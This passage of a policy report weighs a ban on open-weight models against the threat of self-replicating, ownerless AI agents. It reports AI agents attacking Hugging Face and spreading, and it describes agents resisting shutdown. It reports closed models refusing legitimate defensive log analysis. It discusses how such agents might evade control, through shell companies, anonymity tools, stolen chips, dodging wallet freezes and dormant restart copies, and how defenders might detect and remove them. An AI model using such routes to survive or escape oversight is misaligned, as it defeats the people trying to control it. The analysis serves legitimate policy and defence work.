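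Clymer, Wijk and Barnes doubted that basic checks would stop persistent agents. They thought agents could use shell companies to pass the checks, or avoid hosts altogether by buying gaming chips from ordinary shops. They estimated that such chips provided about a tenth of the computing power available for running models. Buying gaming chips looks harder than using shell companies, because a single card holds only a fairly small model and the agent would need to hire or deceive someone with an address to plug it in.

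A host that refuses to check its customers lowers the set-up cost again for every agent that finds it. But its capacity is limited, and it can charge extra for not checking. In the example, a host that added $60 a day to the bill would halve the surplus and stop a 20-day population from growing, even if no one had reported any copies. A government that can't make such a host check identities can still try to limit how many advanced chips the host gets.

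### Stopping the money

Payment controls reduce a copy's surplus, and can reduce it by a larger percentage than they reduce its income. Suppose a copy earns $200 a day and spends $80 on running costs, leaving a surplus of $120. If laundering the money costs 30% of its income, it has $140 left to cover the same running costs, and its surplus falls by half, to $60.

New payment systems are making it easier for software to pay for things, and Qu and colleagues cite x402 and Google's AP2 as showing how a machine could start and complete a payment without a person. Nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet, but the companies that issue Tether and USDC, the most widely used digital dollars, can freeze those tokens in a particular wallet. They first need to know which wallet belongs to the agent, which usually means following a payment from a victim, a customer or a host. An agent could avoid a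 freeze by holding Bitcoin or by spending its income as it arrives, though spending it right away would make it harder to save $1,200 for a successor.

Money stolen by bank transfer is more likely to be recovered. In 2023 the FBI tried to stop about $758 million in fraudulent transfers, and banks put a hold on 71% of it. If the lucky frauds described earlier lost the same share, they would pay for 0.3 successors per copy instead of 1.1. But the FBI's team mostly sees cases that victims report quickly. An agent that moved the money through an uncooperative exchange within minutes would keep much more of it.

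Agents are also easy to rob. Qu and colleagues warn that hostile text in a web page or message could trick an agent into leaking information, wasting its resources or sending its funds to somebody else. An ownerless agent has no bank to reverse the transfer and no obvious way to report the theft to the police. Thieves would presumably exploit this before any government did, and the agents they robbed of all their funds couldn't pay their next bills. This is an ugly form of control, because the money would often go to human criminals.

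### Finding the copies

Detection shortens the time a rogue agent survives. IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, a think-tank report on AI systems that carry out cyberattacks, recommends several complementary layers of detection. Agents that interact with critical infrastructure would have a verifiable credential attached to their traffic. Defenders would also set up *honeypots*, decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do, and use AI to sort through security alerts.

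Several layers of detection work better than one. In the example, if one layer had a 3% chance each day of exposing a copy, copies would survive 33 days on average and found 3.3 successors each. Four such layers, working independently, would cut average survival to just under nine days and successors to 0.9 per copy. Honeypots seem especially well suited to catching agents that spread by theft, since these agents look for badly defended servers full of expensive chips. The copies could warn one another about known decoys, but the warnings would give investigators more messages to intercept.

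Unexplained computing use is a good sign of a rogue agent on a hijacked machine, because the owner of an idle server knows that nothing should be running on it. It is a poor sign on a rented machine, where the cloud company sees a paying customer running a language model, as thousands of others do. Electricity use reveals only the larger installations. An eight-chip server draws roughly ten kilowatts, about as much as several electric heaters running day and night, which would stand out in a flat but not in a warehouse.

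Faster alerts help only if the people reading them act, and OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after an alert in June. A host can also choose not to look, and then detection depends on outsiders noticing what the agent does.

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR were pessimistic in 2024 about holding persistent agents in check. After talking to specialists, they concluded that agents could spread themselves over many small hidden clusters, and that authorities would probably miss most of these if the agents made competent use of known anonymity tools. Their conclusion depends heavily on that competence, and the OpenAI agents on the German wiki left more than 15,000 edits in public view. More capable agents might leave fewer traces, but an agent that has to earn money can't hide completely. It has to find customers, answer them and get paid, so an investigator can hire it, and fraud victims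 can report it. An agent that runs on stolen computing power and sells nothing would be much harder to find, and their doubts apply best to that kind.

### What CNAS proposes

CNAS made its own proposals in *Sovereign Agents*, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post in which an AI agent scores itself against the report's checklist, describes the proposals in some detail.

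CNAS uses the terms a little differently than this report does. Its *persistent* agent is outside human control but has a fixed goal that it can finish, while its *sovereign* agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep itself hosted and change its own goals. Expanded sovereignty adds five more capabilities: getting resources, growing a distributed population, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself.

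An agent's ability to change its own goals probably matters less than this order suggests. An agent with a fixed instruction to make money and set up copies would multiply just as fast as one that had come to value survival, if it had the surplus to do so. The number of such agents depends mostly on what resources they can get and how long they survive.

The recommendations, as Hermes reports them, would affect different stages:

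| CNAS recommendation | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI companies name sovereign agents in their safety frameworks and test for them | Earlier warning of what a model can do |
| Lawmakers require transparency and incident reports | Faster detection |
| Developers and agencies build isolated test environments and kill switches | Better measurements; control over hosted models |
| Congress makes people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm | Fewer launches |
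| A public-private body coordinates the response | Shorter survival |

Hermes favors liability most and calls it the one lever that has never failed. That claim is too strong, because a judgment against an anonymous releaser is unlikely and wouldn't slow the copies already running. The test environments could be more useful than they sound, because nobody has good figures for a real agent's surplus, set-up cost or survival time. An isolated network can't reproduce real customers, but it could show how long an agent survives when defenders are trying to remove it.

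### Taking down many copies at once

The public-private body would be modelled on the Conficker Working Group, which formed to fight a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Every day the infected machines calculated a list of web addresses and checked them for new instructions. The group, which included Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses, registered or blocked the addresses in advance. When a new version of the worm began generating 50,000 addresses a day, the group had to bring in registries from around the world.

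This was closer to a quarantine than to the defeat Hermes describes. The group largely prevented the worm's creators from using the machines they had infected, but it never got most owners to clean them, and more than a million were still infected years later. The quarantine worked because Conficker needed instructions from outside, which an agent that makes its own decisions would not need. The nearest equivalent would be to cut the agent off from its money or, if it rents its model, from the model, but there is no list of addresses to block if it runs its own weights on stolen chips.

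A partial takedown also sets the population back only temporarily. If a sweep removed 900 of 1,000 copies and the rest went on doubling every two weeks, the population would be back to 1,000 in about 46 days. Emotet, a botnet run by people, returned in November 2021, about ten months after police forces from eight countries seized its servers. Surviving agents would do the rebuilding themselves. A sweep works best after other measures have pushed the average number of successors per copy below one, because the survivors then dwindle.

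Closing hosts one at a time gives the agents time to move, so the companies involved would need to act together. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, wants the United States and its European allies to agree on compatible procedures for immediate containment, share information across borders and deploy defensive agents. It also proposes giving companies narrow powers, approved in advance and within rules set by governments, and ensuring that governments have enough technical staff to judge what the companies tell them. Approval in advance seems right, because a cloud company that had to ask a lawyer in each country before closing an account would give the agents days to move.

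A host in a country outside the agreement can ignore all this, but it still needs other networks to carry its traffic. In November 2008, the companies that connected the American hosting firm McColo to the internet cut it off because it housed the control servers of several large botnets, and the world's spam fell by at least half almost overnight. Spam recovered within months as the operators moved elsewhere. Disconnecting a host also cuts off its innocent customers, so the measure suits a few notorious companies and would be hard to use against a large cloud provider in a major country.

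Defenders also have to work out what is attacking them. In a policy game run by RAND, participants advised the US president on a cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. About a week later in game time, they learned that it came from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive. In the example, a population of 20-day copies grows by about 40% in a week, so a week's delay is tolerable with 50 copies but much less so with 50,000, when it adds another 20,000.

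An agent might survive even if every running copy were shut down. The assessment that Hetzscholdt published raises the possibility of a copy that stays dormant until some later event restores it. For a few dollars, an agent could store its instructions, memory and wallet key, with a small script set to restart it in six months. It wouldn't need to store the weights if they were still on public sites. Until the restart, there would be no running agent to detect. Investigators could prevent the restart by emptying or freezing the wallet, but they would have to find the wallet while the agent was still active.

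## What each choice costs and who pays

Living with rogue agents means that defenders would have to keep freezing wallets and closing accounts for as long as anyone could start new agents. Most of the burden would fall on crime victims and on whoever has to keep computers secure. A ban on publishing capable weights might spare defenders some of this work, but it would burden researchers, small companies and countries with no frontier laboratory of their own, almost none of whom have ever misused a model.

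### What researchers would lose

Researchers often have to look inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. *Interpretability* research traces the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and customers of a closed model never see those numbers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) finds closed models generally unsuitable even for evaluating or comparing models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims about a model's abilities and safety.

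Researchers could keep studying GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro for years after a ban, but they would lose access to the newest models, where worrying behaviour is most likely to appear first. How much this matters depends on what replaces free download. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, already lets scientists examine the internal states of widely used open models without running the models themselves. A developer could offer similar access to a private model, like the sandbox that Özcan and colleagues propose. But the developer would choose who gets in, and it has little reason to admit a researcher who might embarrass it. So a ban meant to spare research would need to give researchers a legal right of access.

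### Prices and savings

Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of renting the chips. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that when DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, a million tokens of output cost $2.19, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. The gap has been much smaller for the largest recent models. Running a standard set of tests on Kimi K3 cost $2,437, 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Running them on the weaker GLM-5.2 cost $712.

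These are prices for hosted models. A company that runs its own must also pay for hardware and staff. In an interview quoted by the investor Ben Pouladian, even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he thinks closed models are cheaper.

The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* summarises a working paper by Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle, which estimates that customers could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were at least as good. Most customers didn't switch, so the figure measures savings they missed, not what a ban would have cost them. A ban would also leave existing open models in place and might cover only a few new ones, but people spend much more on AI now than they did in 2025. The figure is still useful as a rough scale, though the Linux Foundation has an interest in it because it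 supports open development and signed the industry letter.

Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what advanced open-weight models contribute to the wider economy, so they relied on comparisons. They cite a projection that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national output in the long run. Open-weight models may not make a similar contribution, since they cost far more to run than most software.

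### Who signed the letter, and why concentration worries them

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, signed by more than 200 companies and organisations, argues that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud companies and application makers, which prevents the economic gains from AI from going to only a few firms. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, which outsiders may be unable to examine.

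Many of the letter's signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia, whose chief executive led the letter, benefits when additional models create demand for its chips. CoreWeave rents out computing power, Together AI hosts open models for paying customers, and Hugging Face's whole business is based on sharing models. Google and OpenAI signed although they sell mostly closed models, which makes the letter somewhat more credible, but signing was easy for them because it didn't commit them to publishing anything. Anthropic, which didn't sign, also earns its money from closed models, though Dario Amodei denies that his aim is to protect this business.

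The worry about concentration is reasonable no matter who raises it. If the law required every new model above some threshold to stay closed, a handful of companies would decide who could use the best AI, for what, and at what price. Scott Alexander expects a ban eventually, but he still thinks open weights could determine whether people own their AI or permanently depend on a company's permission to use it.

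But open weights are only a partial remedy. Taboga argues that customers usually buy a whole service, including reliable servers, contracts and connections to their other software, so large companies can keep their position even when comparable weights are free. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. In the days around the model's release, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while thinly traded futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5% and 2%. Other news moved markets in the same days, so these figures are only weak evidence that investors saw Kimi as a bigger threat to other open developers than to the closed American ones. If they did, a ban would raise those American companies' profits less than their critics suspect, and open weights do less to spread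 power than the letter suggests.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that either releasing a model's weights or keeping them closed can be a mistake. Releasing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate a great deal of power. Both could be true of the same model, and a government would then have to decide which harm was worse.

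### Countries without a frontier laboratory

For most governments, a ban would mean buying AI from companies in the United States or China on terms that those countries could change. They saw how this might work in June, when Washington's export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable for the whole world. Stanford FSI reports that reaction abroad was mainly about the Americans' power to use a "kill switch", and much less about what the model could do. The episode strengthened the case for what many governments call AI sovereignty, meaning enough control over the technology to act on their own interests. (This has nothing to do with sovereign agents.)

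Open models are one way to get some of that control. Many countries mainly want cheap models that work well in local languages, which they could get by adapting a foreign open model. Some have considered pooling their purchasing power and using open models to build an alternative to the American and Chinese systems. If only the United States stopped publishing open models, these countries would depend more on Chinese developers. If China stopped as well, they would have to rely on ageing models or rent hosted ones.

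The US government could offer guaranteed access to closed models in return for safety commitments, but Stanford FSI found that many countries don't trust the US as a long-term partner. Countries with something to bargain with, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy, might get a reliable deal, but poorer ones probably wouldn't. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open weights without providing a well-governed alternative deepens dependence and may reduce what outsiders can see more than it reduces risk. The claim about dependence seems right, but a ban that a government resents could still protect it from attack.

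### Defending a company with a Chinese model

The best argument for using open models in defence comes from Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers with commercial frontier models. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive material inside the company.

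The first account didn't name the models that refused. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on Hugging Face's later technical report, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The technical report says the models refused "a large part of that work", so they may not have refused all of it. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its account is detailed and says explicitly that the experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack.

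Hugging Face could have kept using GLM-5.2 if publishing new weights had been banned in July, but not if American companies had been banned from using Chinese models, which some officials were considering that month. A publication ban would hurt defenders later, when attackers had stolen or rented better models and defenders were still running old ones.

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, security expert Bruce Schneier concludes from the incident that every attempt at control is futile, whether by export rules, kill switches, restricted access or a pause. Most controls apply in only one country and don't affect models that people run locally, and American companies are at best a few months ahead. Attack and defence need the same skills, so a model that can't attack can't defend well. He adds that as AI writes more of the world's software, newer models will attack code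 that older ones wrote. Defenders therefore need the most capable models, and he wants the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced hacking skills.

The argument makes a stronger case for giving defenders access to models than for making the models open. Defenders need a model that answers their questions, and a closed provider could supply one to customers whose identity it had checked. Some American companies already have such access, and Schneier presumes that Hugging Face wasn't among them. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, a reprinted Bloomberg editorial, suggests making the best models widely available for finding flaws and reviewing code, while restricting features that allow large attacks, such as unsupervised internet connections. Hosted access would solve much of the problem Hugging Face had, though defenders would still have to send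 their data to the provider, which could still refuse their requests.

Schneier's word "futile" also goes too far, since even a few months' delay gives software makers time to repair some flaws.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The industry letter assumes that broad access to strong models helps defenders enough to offset the help it gives attackers. Anthropic disputes this, and Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Pouladian, who favours open release and owns Nvidia shares, concedes that an open model answers attackers as well as defenders and can't tell them apart any better than a filter can.

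The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has leaned towards Amodei's side for the short term. Its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, expects AI to help attackers more at first because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker's agent can fail repeatedly and try again, whereas a defender's agent can cause the harm it was meant to prevent, for example by wrongly shutting down a hospital server. The internet-security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, also thinks attackers have the advantage for now. Yet he agrees with Schneier that nobody can prevent sophisticated users from misusing models, and would concentrate on limiting the consequences.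 The attackers' advantage therefore supports a ban only if the ban would keep models from them.

Where defenders have time, AI can help them cheaply. The UK government tested frontier models on systems at nine of its organisations for a month. The models traced weaknesses from one service to another, which traditional scanners can't do, and staff fixed all the critical ones before finding any sign that someone had exploited them. The tokens cost £13,000 in total, or about £1,400 per organisation. At that rate, a year would cost each organisation roughly £17,000. These figures exclude pay for the people who check and repair the code.

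The repairs are the larger burden. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, describes technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand in a month. Organizations then have to install all these updates without breaking anything, and a small hospital has far fewer people to do this than a bank.

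### Crime with an owner and crime without one

People are already using open models to commit crimes. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining agent software built for testing a company's defences with cheap, capable open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an October breach of the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

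The NCSC found that the weaknesses these attackers exploited were not new. Their tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they are also noisy and, for now, easy to detect. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. Much of the harm from these attacks therefore falls on organisations that put off routine security work, and on the customers and patients whose data they hold.

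All this is human misuse. A person chooses the target, pays for the model and collects the money, and the police can arrest that person. The NCSC's warning therefore isn't evidence that ownerless agents are spreading. It is still relevant to the case for banning open weights, because a ban would affect criminals as well as sovereign agents. It's unclear how much a ban would affect criminals, since the agency doesn't say what proportion of attackers used open models rather than resellers. Criminals who lost one source could switch to the other.

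An ownerless agent could do the same kinds of damage, but there would be no one to arrest or to call it off. An agent that starts with an owner can also become ownerless. For example, a gang might start an agent that supports itself by theft, lose control of it, and go to prison while the agent keeps running.

Accepting rogue agents would do the most harm if they began to multiply faster than defenders could remove them. A government can repeal a mistaken ban, though the research and businesses lost in the meantime may not come back, but it can't get rid of a population of agents by changing the law. Everyone would bear the consequences, including people in countries that had no say in whether the weights were published. Pouladian, who would publish models and watch what happens, quotes Amodei's warning that the options for controlling a model are "lost permanently" on release, and admits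 he can't argue this away.

### Waiting for the first small disaster

Alexander makes the most developed case for tolerating these risks for a while. He advises against campaigning for a ban yet because he thinks governments act only after a first disaster, and in Astral Codex Ten he cites the September 11 attacks, Covid and the Hugging Face hack as examples.

He would press for early action only where waiting for that first disaster would be too late, as with a takeover by a superintelligent AI. He thinks even bioterrorism doesn't meet this test. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack in Wikipedia's list of attacks by people outside governments killed no one. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an attack that kills a couple of people and provokes a panic should come first.

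He thinks campaigning now would also fail, because the supporters of open weights are powerful and sincere. He takes their arguments seriously and wants to give them a chance. If open models protect people better than he expects, there may never be a disaster large enough to require a ban.

His own strongest counterargument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the interval between the small improvement and the huge one. Suppose such attacks happen at random, once every two years on average, and the interval lasts two years. The chance of no warning is then

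e^(−0.5 × 2) ≈ 37%

Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If AI tripled their frequency, the chance of no warning would fall to about 5%. But if AI progress also shortened the interval to six months, the chance would be 47%. These numbers are invented, but his reply does depend on progress being slow enough for the extra attacks to happen. He also expects hacking alone to frighten governments into acting.

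The autumn partly tested that expectation. AI-assisted attacks rose sharply, and one reportedly reached the European Commission, but neither the United States nor Britain had banned open weights by early December. This suggests that a government can get used to a gradual rise in attacks, especially when its own experts say that better passwords and prompt software updates would stop most of them. The test isn't conclusive, because Alexander had in mind billions of dollars in damage.

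For persistent agents, the first half of his plan looks sound. Early agents would probably be clumsy and easy to notice, like those on the German wiki, so there should be warnings. The second half is doubtful, because a ban can't recall the model that caused the disaster. Even proposing a ban would give people a reason to download that model quickly, and developers a reason to publish their next model before the law took effect.

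Whether this defeats the plan depends on how dangerous the published models already are. If agents running on them can do limited damage but can't outpace takedowns, a late ban still stops the release of models that could. If the published models are enough for agents to multiply, the ban comes too late to prevent that. The biological case is worse, because repairing software doesn't make an old model less dangerous there. Waiting is therefore a reasonable plan for ordinary hacking but a poor one for biology. For persistent agents, it relies on the first disaster involving a model too weak to cause a second, much larger one.

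### A break-even sum

A simple calculation helps to show what people are disagreeing about. It is an illustration, and none of its inputs is an estimate. Let H be the harm expected each year from misuse and ownerless agents, after whatever defences governments would build anyway. Let s be the share of that harm that arises through open weights, f the fraction of that share that a ban would prevent, and C the yearly cost of the ban. The ban pays for itself if

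H × s × f > C

With s at 0.5 and f at 0.6, the ban averts 30% of the harm, so H has to be more than 3.3 times C for the ban to be worth its cost. If the ban cost $25 billion a year, a figure borrowed from the estimate of possible savings for 2025, the harm would have to exceed about $83 billion a year, nearly 30 times what Americans reported losing to business email compromise in 2023. A narrow ban that cost $3 billion a year and averted the same share of the harm would need only $10 billion of harm a year.

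| Term | In the example | The dispute that sets it |
|---|---|---|
| H, expected harm | Unknown | Whether defenders can remove agents faster than they spread, and whether AI helps attackers more |
| s, share through open weights | 0.5 | Whether agents and criminals could do as well with rented or stolen closed models |
| f, fraction prevented | 0.6 | Whether China would take part, and how much the models already published can do |
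| C, cost of the ban | Unknown | How far research, competition, defence and other countries' independence rely on new open models |

The value of f is generous, because f should count only harm that disappears, not crimes that move to a closed model. If the United States acted alone while Chinese developers kept publishing open weights, f might be 0.05, and the ban would avert 2.5% of the harm. If s could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 and f from 0.1 to 0.8, the share of harm averted ranges from 2% to 64%. People who agree on the danger and the cost can therefore still disagree about the ban because they estimate s and f differently.

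The comparison also depends on whose losses a government counts. If it counts only those of its own citizens, it will underestimate the harm of a ban, because it will overlook losses to researchers and companies abroad. A country whose laboratories publish weights will also tend to underestimate the harm of allowing publication, because much of that harm will happen elsewhere.

Most bans would only postpone the harm, so their value depends partly on how long they stay in force. Suppose open weights would cause $50 billion of harm a year, and a ban costing $20 billion a year delays that harm by 18 months. The ban averts $75 billion of harm, which makes it worthwhile if the government lifts it after 18 months, at a cost of $30 billion, but not if the government keeps it for five years, at a cost of $100 billion. If defenders used the 18-month delay to reduce the harm by a tenth for the following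 ten years, the benefit would rise by $50 billion to $125 billion, and even the five-year ban would be worthwhile.

Irreversible harm can outweigh everything else in the calculation. World output is very roughly $120 trillion a year. If losing control of AI agents cost the world just one year's output, and the chance of it happening in a given year were one in a thousand, the expected harm would be $120 billion a year. A ban that averted 30% of this would be worth $36 billion a year. If the chance were one in ten thousand, the same ban would be worth $3.6 billion a year. Nobody can measure probabilities this small well enough to choose between them. A ban could also do lasting harm if it left a few companies or governments with power that nobody could later take back.

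The break-even calculation also leaves out what a developer could learn by waiting to publish. Suppose publishing a model would bring $15 billion in benefits, with a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. Publishing now is worth $5 billion on average (15 − 10), so the calculation favors it. But if a year of testing would show for certain whether the model was dangerous, and would cost $2 billion in lost benefits, the developer could wait and publish only if the model was safe. The average gain would then be $11.7 billion (0.9 × 13). If the tests revealed nothing, publishing after the delay would be worth only $3 billion (13 − 10), less than publishing at once. Alexander and Pouladian expect to learn more from what happens after release than from tests before it. They may be right, but by then it would be too late to withdraw that model.
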